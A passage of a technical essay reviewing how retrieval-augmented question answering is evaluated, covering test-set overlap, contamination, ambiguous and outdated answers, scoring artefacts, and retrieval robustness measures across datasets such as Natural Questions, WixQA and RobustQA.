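The best-known audit, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020), examined how much of a test set a model could have memorised. It compared the test questions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions with the training questions of the same datasets. All three datasets use random splits. There are no exact duplicates, but a random split can easily put one wording of a question in the training set and another in the test set.

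They defined two kinds of overlap. A test question has answer overlap if at least one of its accepted answers is also an accepted answer to a training question. Two otherwise unrelated questions would count if the answer to both is David Bowie. A program can check this after removing differences in capitalization, punctuation, articles and spacing.

Question overlap is a stricter measure, since it requires a training question that paraphrases the test question and has the same answer. For example, the test set of Natural Questions has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Programs are unreliable at spotting paraphrases, so Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel had three expert annotators check a random sample of 1,000 questions from each test set. For each test question, the annotators saw up to 50 training questions with similar answers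 and marked any that asked the same thing. If no training question had a similar answer, the test question counted as new. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100 questions.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer overlap | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question overlap | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it lists an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions, which creates more chances for a match. The question overlap is harder to dismiss, because 81 of the 100 repeated questions examined differed from the training question by only one or two words.

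They then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answer appears in the training set, and on questions whose answer doesn't appear there at all. These are the percentages of exactly right answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAG system | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
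| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, no retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The original RAG system scored 70.7% on questions repeated from the training set and 24.8% on questions that did not overlap with it. Copying an answer from the training set worked about as well as BART, a language model that answered from memory. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because common answers such as countries and famous people are less likely to be in the no-overlap group, and questions about them may be easier anyway.

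T5-11B's results show how this could affect a robustness score. On repeated questions its $m$ is 0.77, so bad documents can spoil many right answers. On questions with no overlap $m$ is only 0.09, so the no-degradation rate would be at least 0.90 even if retrieval ruined every right answer. An average over the whole set combines questions that mostly test whether documents disturb memorised answers with questions that can show almost no harm. Neither group is much like a customer's question about a manual, where the model has memorised nothing but the company still wants to know whether it reads the manual accurately.

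### Contamination in newer models

Researchers had fine-tuned T5, BART and the retrieval systems on the training questions before testing them. Most robustness studies now prompt an off-the-shelf model instead, so overlap between the training and test questions matters less directly. The corresponding worry is contamination, meaning that the model's training text included the test questions, perhaps with their answers. This would not be surprising, since the question sets have been on the public web for years.

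In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers searched their training text for word sequences that also occur in test questions. They flagged about half of Natural Questions as contaminated, but estimated that this had raised the models' scores by less than two points. The estimated effect might be so small because such a search can flag a question whose wording is common on the web even if the answer never appears next to it. The result also covers only one family of models. Developers of closed models rarely release their training data, so outsiders usually can't repeat the check, and it's largely unknown how far the leading models of 2026 have memorised these sets.

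Some indirect evidence also suggests that training directly on these questions matters less than it used to. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned open models to answer without any documents, the models usually improved only a little. One might expect a larger gain if a third of the test questions had near-copies in the training data and the models had memorised them. But Shen and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which may be too little for memorisation, and the models may have already known many of the answers.

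Whether a model learned an answer from a leaked question or from Wikipedia makes little difference to a robustness score. Either way, $m$ rises and the test becomes less like a test on a private collection that the model has never seen. Removing the leaked questions from Natural Questions would still leave questions about facts that are widely available on the web.

### Well-known subjects

The popularity of a question's subject affects the retriever as well as the model. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built EntityQuestions from simple facts in Wikidata, many of them about obscure people and places. A dense retriever trained on Natural Questions put an answer in its top 20 passages for only about half of these questions, while BM25 did so for over 70%. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever is well ahead of BM25.

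A question set full of famous subjects affects the no-degradation rate in two opposing ways. The model already knows more of the answers, so retrieval can spoil more of them, which lowers the rate. But the retriever also finds better passages, so the model has to cope with bad ones less often, which raises the rate. A company that sells obscure products could see the reverse of both effects, and might not notice the change if it looked only at the overall rate.

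The retrieval part of this problem may have shrunk. Using ColBERTv2, a newer dense retriever, Park and Lee found an answer in the top five passages for 67% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and for 68% of those in Natural Questions. However, this only checks whether the answer string appears. Many PopQA answers are generic, such as occupations, and "politician" can easily appear in a passage about somebody else, which would make retrieval look better than it is.

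PopQA is useful for robustness work because it records how popular each subject is, so researchers can report results for obscure and famous subjects separately. Natural Questions has no such measure.

### Ambiguous questions

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), who built AmbigQA, found that more than half of the questions in the short-answer version of Natural Questions are ambiguous. The ambiguity is often hard to see until someone looks up the answer. A question such as "Who ruled France in 1830?" could reasonably be answered with either Charles X or Louis-Philippe, because Louis-Philippe replaced Charles X after the July Revolution that year.

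Retrieval can move a model from one valid reading of a question to another. Park and Lee give the example of a TriviaQA question, "What is a 'Scotch Bonnet'?", whose answer key lists the chili pepper. The retriever found one passage about the pepper and another about a sea snail of the same name, and the model answered with the snail. If the model would have answered "chili pepper" without retrieval, the no-degradation rate counts this as a spoiled answer, even though the snail is a valid answer to the question as worded.

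Documents will also sometimes move a model towards the reading in the answer key. These gains offset the losses in accuracy, but not in the no-degradation rate, which counts only the losses. Suppose documents make a model switch between valid readings on 10% of the questions, half the time towards the key and half the time away from it. Accuracy stays the same, but the no-degradation rate drops by 0.05 even though the answers are not really worse.

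Ambiguous questions can also hide the harm a bad document does. If the model answers from memory using a valid reading that the answer key doesn't cover, the answer is scored as wrong. A bad document can then turn that answer into nonsense without lowering measured accuracy. I would guess that the first effect is larger for models that know most of the answers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

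### Answers that have gone out of date

Some answers were right when an annotator wrote them but have since changed. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in the short-answer version of Natural Questions have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. One question in the set is how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and the answer in the key is 14. Park and Lee retrieved one passage that gives 14 members as of May 2017 and another that gives 15 as of June 2018. The model chose the more recent figure, which doesn't match the key.

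Whether this biases the score up or down depends on the age of the collection the retriever searches. Suppose a recent model gives the current answer to a question without retrieval, and the marking program rejects it. If the retriever then searches the 2018 Wikipedia, the model copies the old answer and gets full marks. Retrieval has made the answer worse for a user, but the benchmark records an improvement, so the model looks more robust than it is.

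Live web search causes the opposite error. A model that has memorized the old answer is marked right without retrieval but wrong when it retrieves the current one, so retrieval appears to hurt accuracy even though it improved the answer. This is one good reason to use the frozen Wikipedia, which is roughly as old as the answer keys. The match isn't perfect, so Cuconasu and colleagues supplemented the 2018 collection with the pages the original annotators had used.

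### Right answers marked wrong

A program that marks answers by looking for a fixed string will reject some correct ones. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked answers to a sample of Natural Questions by hand. The measured accuracy of InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, was nearly 60 points higher when people marked its answers than when a program required an exact match. In more than half of the program's mistakes, the rejected answer meant the same as the answer key but used different words.

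Most recent robustness studies use a more lenient rule that accepts any response containing an accepted answer. This lets long responses count as correct, but it still rejects "Roosevelt" if the answer key has only "President Roosevelt".

If the program rejects a correct answer both with and without retrieval, the question counts as undamaged in the no-degradation rate, which hides any real harm and makes the model look more robust. If the program accepts the answer without retrieval but rejects a reworded version of it with retrieval, the model looks less robust. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether the documents change how the model phrases its answers.

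An experiment that Mazuryk and colleagues repeated shows how large this effect can be. Cuconasu and colleagues had reported that adding random documents could make answers more accurate, by up to about 35%. They had prompted the model to answer in at most five tokens and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and they had cut off every response after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues got the same pattern with the original models and settings, then changed the settings one after another. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, when the input always includes the right passage, placed next to the question.

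| Settings | No random documents | 14 random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| With the chat format the model expects | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Also allowing 100 tokens | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Also dropping the five-token limit and "NO-RES" | 87.0% | 85.1% |

Random documents seem to help a lot with the original settings and hurt a lot with the chat format, but by the last row they make almost no difference. The model's reading ability was the same throughout. In the original settings without random documents, 73.6% of its responses contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores to fill in, and nearly all of those were wrong. With the chat format, many responses hit the 15-token limit before reaching the answer, more often when there were more documents.

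Other newer open models did not share Llama 3's huge apparent gain. Even with the original settings, Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 were most accurate with no random documents and less accurate with ten or more. With the settings in the last row, none of the five models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, gained noticeably from random documents. With a different wording of the instruction, Qwen2.5 still gained slightly, from 76.1% to 78.4%. Mazuryk and colleagues used the same string matching throughout, so the changes came from the prompt and the length limit. However, a marker reading the responses would have noticed the underscores and half-finished sentences immediately.

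String matching seems to be less of a problem when the settings are sensible and the aim is to compare methods. Dekel and colleagues scored their defence against planted documents with both string matching and a language model judge. The defence beat the standard method either way, and in most cases its lead was larger with the judge. A buyer could probably use string matching to tell which of the two was better, but not by how much.

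## One robustness study before and after it was widened

In May 2025, *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on questions answered from Wikipedia. A revised edition adds web search queries, customer support and scientific claim checking. It must date from August 2025 or later because it includes GPT-5. Comparing the old and new material should give some idea of how far a result from the Wikipedia questions carries over to the other tasks.

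Earlier researchers often mixed relevant passages with irrelevant or misleading ones by hand, and found models easy to distract. Cao and colleagues thought these handmade distractors were too unlike real search results, so they studied naturally imperfect retrieval by giving the models whatever a search returned.

### Three measures, worked out for one question

Let $f(q,k,o)$ be the score of a model's answer to question $q$ when it receives $k$ documents in order $o$, and let $f(q,0)$ be its score without documents. $Q$ is the set of questions, $K$ the set of retrieval sizes and $O$ the set of orders. The no-degradation rate (NDR) used in the earlier sections is then

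$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K||O|}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Retrieval size robustness (RSR) compares each answer with the answers the model gave when it had fewer documents. It counts a success only if the score is at least as high as at every smaller size:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{1}{|Q|(|K|-1)|O|}\sum_{q,o}\sum_{i>1}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\ \text{for all } j<i\big]$$

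Retrieval order robustness (ROR) depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores across different orders of the same documents. For scores between 0 and 1 this is at most 0.5, so Cao and colleagues double it and subtract the result from 1:

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K|}\sum_{q,k}\Big(1-2\,\sigma_{o}\big[f(q,k,o)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a model correctly says what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for when it has no documents. It then answers the same question with six numbers of documents and three orders. Here are some invented results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

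| Documents | Search engine's order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fourteen of the 18 answers are right, so the NDR for this question is 14/18, or 0.78.

For RSR, the row for five documents is only a baseline, which leaves 15 answers to judge. Three of them are wrong even though the model had answered the question correctly with fewer documents. These are the answers at 25 and 50 documents in the search engine's order and at 50 in the shuffled order. RSR is therefore 12/15, or 0.80. The wrong answer at five documents in the shuffled order does not lower RSR, because there is no smaller size to compare it with.

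For ROR, the three orders agree at 10, 75 and 100 documents, and each of these rows contributes 1. In the other three rows, one answer differs from the other two, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47 and a contribution of only about 0.06 per row. The average over the six rows is 0.53. ROR is the harshest of the measures on this question because a single disagreement lowers a row's contribution by nearly the maximum.

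A model that always answers a question wrongly scores 1 on all three measures. This is one reason robustness scores need to be read together with accuracy. The revised edition also reports performance-weighted robustness, which accounts for answer quality.

### What the first edition found

The first edition used 1,500 questions, 500 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA. ASQA's questions are ambiguous, and their somewhat longer answers combine facts from several sources. Cao and colleagues used Wikipedia as of June 2024 rather than the usual 2018 copy, and split its 6 million articles into about 20 million passages. They searched the passages with BM25 and with a dense retriever, averaged the results, and tried the six retrieval sizes and three orders in the table above.

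The study used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of string matching to decide whether each response agreed with the reference answer. This avoids a problem that auditors found in string matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it adds some noise of its own. The Llama judge agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of a sample of 2,000 responses, so at least one of the two was wrong on the other 7%. If a model always answered correctly but the judge rejected 5% of its answers at random, the model's ROR would be about 0.87 rather than 1. The effect should be smaller in practice, because a judge would probably make the same mistake on similar answers.

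All 11 models scored above 80% on each of the three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. The paper calls this "surprisingly high retrieval robustness". Because each answer was marked right or wrong, an ROR score of 0.90 means that about one set of documents in nine gave a right answer in some orders and a wrong one in others. Most models did slightly better with the best documents at the end of the input, next to the question, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the search engine's own order.

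Larger models were more accurate but not always more robust. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more robust overall than the 70-billion-parameter version. The difference came mainly from the no-degradation rate, and Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to larger models already knowing more answers. In the notation from the earlier audits, $m$ rose with size and $h$ did not fall enough to offset the increase.

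Mistral Large was more accurate than o3-mini without documents but less accurate with them. Retrieval also lowered Mistral Large's own accuracy, and made its answers worse on about 14% of the questions. A company that planned to use retrieval but tested the two models without it would have picked the less accurate one.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much such failures reduce accuracy by imagining a system that always keeps the better of two answers, one written with documents and one without. This would raise accuracy by about 12 percentage points for both Mistral Large and o3-mini. They also found large gains from always choosing the best answer across retrieval sizes and orders, and concluded that each question has its own best order.

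These calculations probably overstate what better robustness could achieve. If a model answers several times and someone who knows the right answer picks the best attempt, accuracy will rise even if the attempts differ only at random. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time with documents and 70% without, and the two results are independent, at least one answer will be right 91% of the time. A system that doesn't know the right answer can't achieve that 21-point gain. The gain from choosing among orders also doesn't show that particular orders suit particular questions, since it would appear even if order had only a random effect.

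They also tried two ways of making models more robust. In one, the model first drafted an answer from memory, then received the draft with the documents. This consistently made the models more robust, but it seemed to limit the best accuracy they could reach, presumably because they stuck to the draft when the documents were better. In the other, the model picked out the relevant documents before answering. This did not help, although similar methods had worked against handmade distractors. Cao and colleagues suspect that the irrelevant passages a real retriever finds are harder to recognise.

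They concluded that builders of RAG systems need not worry much about whether to retrieve, how many documents to use or how to order them. This is reasonable advice for Wikipedia questions if average accuracy matters most, since most models became more accurate with more documents. It is less reassuring for builders whose users would notice if a previously correct answer became wrong.

Cao and colleagues listed their focus on open-domain question answering as a limitation, and named fact checking and code completion as other uses. But they said that their measures would work for any task whose answers receive a numerical score. One can compute the measures for such tasks, but it is less clear whether an RSR of 0.80 means the same thing on different tasks. The revised edition makes this question important.

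### Customer support, web queries and scientific claims

The revised edition has 1,891 items. It keeps Natural Questions and HotpotQA, drops ASQA, and adds MS MARCO, WixQA and SciFact-Open.

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of these to the case of the hypothetical company that wants an assistant to answer from its own manuals. It contains 6,221 help articles from the website-building platform Wix, along with questions that the articles should answer. Two of its question sets have 200 items each. In one, support experts wrote complete answers (median 172 tokens) to real customer queries. In the other, a language model condensed customers' conversations with a chatbot into short questions and answers (median answer 50 tokens). Experts then followed the instructions in each of these answers to check that they solved the problem. A third, much larger set consists of questions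 that GPT-4o generated from the articles.

One customer in the expert-written set can't get into an old email account to change a password, but has a recovery phone number. The reference answer gives 11 steps for recovering the account by text message, then 11 more for changing its email address, and draws on two articles. About 27% of the expert-written answers need more than one article.

*SciFact-Open* (2022) tests how well systems judge scientific claims, rather than answer questions, using a collection of 500,000 research abstracts. Annotators couldn't read every abstract for each claim, so they checked only those that four existing systems had ranked highest. They may therefore have missed evidence that a newer system would find. Systems developed on smaller collections scored at least 15 points lower on this one. The evidence was also sometimes less clear-cut than in a typical trivia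 question, because some abstracts supported only a special case of the claim.

In the revised edition, the models' overall robustness stayed above 75%, but their robustness on WixQA fell sharply. Cao and colleagues chart the scores for each dataset without printing the values, so readers have to judge the size of the fall by eye.

A model could score above 75% overall and still score very low on customer support, so a company that mainly answers support questions would learn little from the overall score. Suppose a model scored 0.45 on WixQA and 0.88 on each of the other four datasets. Its average over the five datasets would be 0.79. If WixQA supplied 200 of the 1,891 items and every item counted equally, the average would be 0.83.

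The ranking of the models also varied. GPT-5 usually came out ahead, but its smaller variant, GPT-5 mini, beat it on MS MARCO, even though MS MARCO is also a question-answering set. Many of its queries need longer answers, and a difference in how the two models write these could be enough to reverse their order. One reversal doesn't establish that rankings generally fail to carry over between datasets, but it would matter to a buyer choosing between these two models.

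Cao and colleagues also let models decide whether to search by offering retrieval as a tool, which GPT-5 used only 33% of the time. Searching less can raise a model's no-degradation rate (NDR) without making the model any better at handling bad passages. Suppose retrieval spoils 10% of a model's answers when the model always receives documents. If it instead searches for a random third of the questions and answers the rest from memory, retrieval can spoil only about 3% of its answers, and its NDR rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

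Skipping the search would often be a mistake for questions about a company's private manuals. NDR would not detect that mistake, just as it does not detect when a model ignores its documents. A test of such a system would have to record the wrong answers that a search could have prevented.

### How the scoring affects robustness

The drop from above 80% in the first edition to above 75% in the second may not be due to wider coverage, because the editions also differ in their models, judges and document orders. Comparing datasets within the second edition is fairer, because that edition tested the same models on every dataset. In that comparison, customer support looks much harder than Wikipedia trivia.

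However, WixQA differs from the trivia sets in three ways at once. The task is to write a longer, practical answer, the knowledge source is a help centre, and the revision scores answers with ROUGE-2. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a response shares with the reference answer. The score can take many values between 0 and 1, while an answer to a trivia question is usually right or wrong.

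This difference can greatly change RSR. Suppose a model receives 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 documents in turn, and its answers to one question get ROUGE-2 scores of 0.162, 0.158, 0.165, 0.160, 0.164 and 0.161. Only the third score is at least as high as every earlier one, so RSR is 1/5, or 0.20. A customer might find all six answers equally good. If a judge marked all six as right, RSR would be 1.

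One can work out what RSR would be if the number of documents had no effect on quality and the scores varied only by chance. On a continuous score without ties, each of the first $i$ scores is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the latest one is highest is therefore $1/i$. Averaged over the five sizes that RSR judges, this gives

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15+\frac16\right)=0.29$$

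Now suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The latest answer counts as a success if it is right or if all $i$ answers so far are wrong, which has probability $p+(1-p)^i$. With $p=0.8$, the average over the same five sizes is 0.81.

Pure noise gives an RSR of 0.81 with one kind of scoring and 0.29 with the other, so a model could be as stable on WixQA as on trivia and still score far lower.

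Real answers are not independent, because some questions are harder than others, and this makes the difference larger. If a model always gets the same 80% of trivia questions right and the other 20% wrong, its RSR is 1. On a continuous score, the model could also do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, but its expected RSR is still 0.29 as long as each answer's score varies slightly by chance from one size to the next.

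The change of scoring affects the other two measures differently. For NDR, the table is based on the assumption that answers with and without documents are equally good on average. For ROR on a continuous score, the assumption is that scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Measure under pure noise | Right or wrong, 80% accuracy | Continuous score |
|---|---|---|
| NDR | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| RSR | 0.81 | 0.29 |
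| ROR | 0.55 | 0.93 |

NDR and RSR count every drop equally, however small, so a continuous score lowers them. ROR depends on the size of the differences, so small fluctuations in a continuous score hardly affect it. Changing the scoring could therefore make the same model look much less robust to the number of documents and more robust to their order.

Cao and colleagues summarise robustness with a geometric mean. For right-or-wrong scoring, the geometric mean of the three noise values is 0.72. This baseline is not very far below the scores of the weaker models in the first edition, but it would be lower at the accuracy those models actually reached. The best models scored above 0.90, so their answers were clearly more consistent than random variation would produce.

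A continuous score also lets NDR record losses on questions the model answers wrongly without retrieval. Right-or-wrong scoring can't record a loss on those questions, so retrieval can do little measured harm on unfamiliar material, where the model has few right answers to lose. With ROUGE-2, even a useless answer usually shares a few word pairs with the reference, and NDR records a loss if an equally useless answer given with retrieval shares slightly fewer. The formula $1-mh$ therefore no longer applies.

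Ignoring very small drops would reduce the problem. For example, with the same random variation as in the table, counting only drops of more than 0.05 raises the chance that an answer avoids a recorded drop against one earlier answer from 0.50 to 0.76. An appendix to the revised edition presents a softer version of RSR. Any such rule still requires deciding how large a drop must be to matter to a user, and ROUGE-2 gives little help with that.

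### What happens when a language model marks the support answers

ROUGE-2 also favors copied wording on WixQA, because the experts who wrote the reference answers were told to copy from the help articles as much as possible. A response that repeats the articles' wording can therefore score well, while a correct paraphrase scores badly. A response to the locked-out customer that omits the step of choosing a text message loses only a few word pairs, but the customer may be unable to get back into the account.

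Cohen and colleagues scored four models on WixQA with ROUGE-2 and also had GPT-4o judge how much of the essential information each response contained. These are the results on the expert-written questions with a dense retriever:

| Model | ROUGE-2 | Judged factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.79 |

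Gemini 2.0 Flash has the highest ROUGE-2 score and the lowest factuality score, as it also did with BM25. GPT-4o judged its own answers, which may have helped it rank first on factuality, but that doesn't explain why Gemini scored lower than Claude. If the judge was right, a buyer who relied on ROUGE-2 for these questions would have picked the model that left out the most information or got the most wrong.

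These scores measure answer quality rather than robustness, but they give reason to doubt that a drop in ROUGE-2 usually means a worse answer. To check their results, Cao and colleagues had language models judge the answers to 50 WixQA items. RSR was about 47%, still far below the scores above 80% that models reached on Wikipedia questions in the first edition. Word overlap therefore does not seem to have been the only problem.

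However, a judge that gives several grades also has a low noise baseline. Cohen and colleagues' judging instructions describe five levels, from a poor match to a complete one. If random scores fell equally often on all five levels, RSR over six sizes would average 0.40. If they fell on the levels 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of the time, from lowest to highest, it would average 0.46. With that kind of grading, an RSR of 0.47 would be about what one would expect if answer quality did not depend on the number of documents.

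If the judges had marked answers only as right or wrong, an RSR of 0.47 would mean that answers tended to get worse as documents were added. Under that kind of marking, independent random variation can't bring RSR below about 0.56, whatever the accuracy. The same RSR can therefore reflect harmless variation or serious harm, depending on the number of grades. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on an RSR of 0.47 could also be as large as 0.14 in either direction.

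The rank correlations in this check ranged from 0.45 to 0.79, so the choice of scoring still affects how models compare. A buyer might be able to tell a very robust model from a very fragile one this way, but shouldn't rely on small differences.

### Differences in the task and the source

None of this shows that models are as robust on customer support as on trivia. There are good reasons to expect difficulties, some of which appear in Cohen and colleagues' retrieval results. With five articles per question, their dense retriever scored an average of 0.81 for finding the information needed for the expert-written answers and 0.67 for the short answers drawn from conversations. BM25 did worse on both, at 0.73 and 0.55. A model would often have had to answer without some of the information it needed.

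Unlike Wikipedia, the help centre also has articles about features that customers have requested. These make up about a third of its articles, and most describe features that Wix does not support. Such an article could closely match a customer's question while describing something the customer can't do, and a model that misread it might give instructions for a feature that doesn't exist. Many models may handle these articles well, but a trivia benchmark doesn't test whether they do.

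The size of the collection may matter too. If a system treats each help article as one document, a request for 100 documents returns 1.6% of the help centre. The same request returns a negligible share of Wikipedia's 20 million passages, many of which may be relevant if the subject is popular. On WixQA, the lower-ranked documents are more likely to concern other products or settings, so adding documents could do more harm there even if the model reads both collections equally well.

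Other difficulties come from the task. A trivia answer may need only one fact, so extra documents can leave it unchanged. The reply to the locked-out customer needs two procedures in the right order, and each additional document gives the model another chance to combine steps from similar articles or leave one out. But a long answer can also be partly right, so one bad passage is less likely to ruin it completely.

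*SciFact-Open* gives a limited check on these explanations because it changes both the task and the source, but a verdict on a claim is still either right or wrong. Cao and colleagues found the sharp fall on WixQA rather than on *SciFact-Open*, which fits the idea that scoring plays a large part. There are other possible reasons, though. For example, verdicts are short, and a model that has misread the evidence can still guess correctly because there are only a few verdicts to choose from.

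Separating the effects of task, source and scoring would require a crossed design that varies each independently. Without such a study, the company with the manuals can't use the fall on WixQA to estimate how many more of its customers would get a worse answer, but it still has good reason to test its assistant on its own support questions.

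## Experiments that change the knowledge source

Other researchers have changed the collection that a system searches while still asking mostly for short answers, so the source's effect is easier to see than with WixQA. They measured accuracy rather than a no-degradation rate, but their figures sometimes put an upper or lower bound on that rate.

### Retrievers outside their training data

In 2021, Thakur and colleagues released BEIR, a benchmark that tests retrievers on collections from many domains. Dense retrievers that did best on their training domain often did worse than BM25 on the others. BEIR tests only whether a system finds the right documents, so Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) built *RobustQA*, which also tests the answers.

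It covers web search, biomedicine, finance, lifestyle, recreation, technology, science and writing. The first two domains reuse existing question sets. For the other six, professional annotators read documents already known to be relevant to each question and highlighted up to three short spans of text that answer it. Auditors checked a random 10% of the work and sent it back if fewer than 90% of the answers were valid. A second annotator for each question would have cost too much, so agreement between annotators was not measured.

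The table shows how often the top five passages contained an answer. A reranker is a slower model that reads the question together with each passage and reorders the first results.

| Retriever | Training questions | Natural Questions | Average of the eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues | Natural Questions | 72.2% | 39.9% |
| BM25 | None | 45.0% | 48.1% |
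| BM25 with reranker | Natural Questions | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| BM25 with reranker | MS MARCO | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| ColBERTv2 | MS MARCO | 66.5% | 62.8% |

The older dense retriever lost 32 points outside Natural Questions, while BM25 gained 3. But ColBERTv2 is also dense and lost only 4, so dense vectors alone don't explain the loss. The reranker's results also depended on its training questions. Training it on Natural Questions instead of MS MARCO's web queries raised its score by 6 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 7 elsewhere.

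Newer dense retrievers don't all beat word matching either. *mmRAG* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines questions from six datasets with a collection of text, tables and facts from Freebase. The top result was relevant for 14% of questions with Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever and for 61% with BM25. Of two newer dense retrievers, BGE reached 70% and GTE 50%. This comparison favours BM25 and BGE, because language models judged only passages that one of those two had ranked highly, and the benchmark treats all others as irrelevant.

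Measuring answer quality avoids this bias, and by that measure the retrievers differed little. When the large model GLM-4-Plus answered from the top three passages, its average score was 0.30 with GTE, 0.29 with BM25 and 0.28 with BGE. Training GTE and BGE further on the benchmark's own training questions raised the scores to 0.36 and 0.35. A company with a few thousand past customer questions might gain more from such training than from switching retrievers.

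### Unfamiliar sources and longer answers

Han and colleagues also tested complete systems, including one that used Flan-T5-xxl, an 11-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on Natural Questions. Its F1 score for word overlap was 57.6 on Natural Questions but averaged only 35.5 over the eight domains. This large drop may not be due only to the change of source, because most of the domains also have longer answers.

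| Questions | Average answer length (words) | Answer in ColBERTv2's top five | F1 of Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.3 | 66.5% | 57.6 |
| Web search | 1.7 | 78.4% | 77.2 |
| Biomedicine | 2.4 | 61.3% | 47.0 |
| Writing | 6.6 | 75.4% | 34.4 |
| Lifestyle | 8.7 | 69.1% | 28.5 |
| Recreation | 7.2 | 65.1% | 28.0 |
| Science | 7.8 | 51.9% | 25.2 |
| Technology | 8.7 | 50.8% | 24.6 |
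| Finance | 9.4 | 50.5% | 18.9 |

The model did best on the two domains whose answers are about as short as those in Natural Questions. Lifestyle questions have more accepted answers, which makes finding one somewhat easier. ColBERTv2 found an answer slightly more often on these questions than on Natural Questions, but F1 was only half as high. One lifestyle question asks what tricks people have used to get flight upgrades. A model that gives two correct words when the reference answer has nine gets an F1 of only 36. In the finance domain, Han and colleagues found that models trained on Natural Questions tended to reply with a name or short phrase even when they had picked the right passage.

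*RobustQA* also gives some evidence that rankings carry over to new sources for question-answering models but not for retrievers. I compared the order of the five question-answering models on Natural Questions with their order on the eight-domain average. Nine of the ten pairs stayed in the same order, and the tenth was a near tie. Among the seven retrievers tested, only nine of the 21 pairs kept their order (Kendall's tau of −0.14), so Natural Questions would have been no better than chance for choosing a retriever.

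Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization*, ran a test in which answer length matters less. They tested Atlas-XL, which trains its retriever and answering model together, on the biomedical questions from *RobustQA*. It got 41.2% of the answers exactly right after training on Natural Questions with Wikipedia, and 69.7% after training on biomedical questions with PubMed. Some of this gain may come from learning how answers in that question set are worded rather than from learning to use PubMed. Companies now usually prompt a model that hasn't been trained on one particular question set, so they may see a smaller gap.

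### Ten sources in one collection

In *RAG in the Wild*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested seven general-purpose models without any such training. The study appeared in Findings of ACL in July 2026, when its strongest model, GPT-4o, was two years old. The models searched MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens from ten sources: Wikipedia, PubMed, arXiv, a larger set of academic papers, GitHub, Stack Exchange, mathematics, books and two collections of web pages. As in many real systems, the retriever received no information about which source held the answer.

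The questions came from six sets. SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers, and Xu and colleagues removed those whose writers had used Wikipedia. SciQ contains short science questions, while MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams. The table shows how much the model's score changed, as a percentage of its score without retrieval, when it received five passages from the whole collection. A rise from 1% to 2% correct would therefore count as +100%.

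| Model | SimpleQA | SciQ | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +779% | +29% | +15% | +12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3,299% | +52% | +14% | +29% |
| Qwen3 4B | +398% | +21% | +4% | +10% |
| Qwen3 8B | +338% | +3% | +3% | +8% |
| Qwen3 32B | +232% | −6% | +1% | +2% |
| GPT-4o mini | +180% | −8% | −1% | +2% |
| GPT-4o | +35% | −4% | −1% | 0% |

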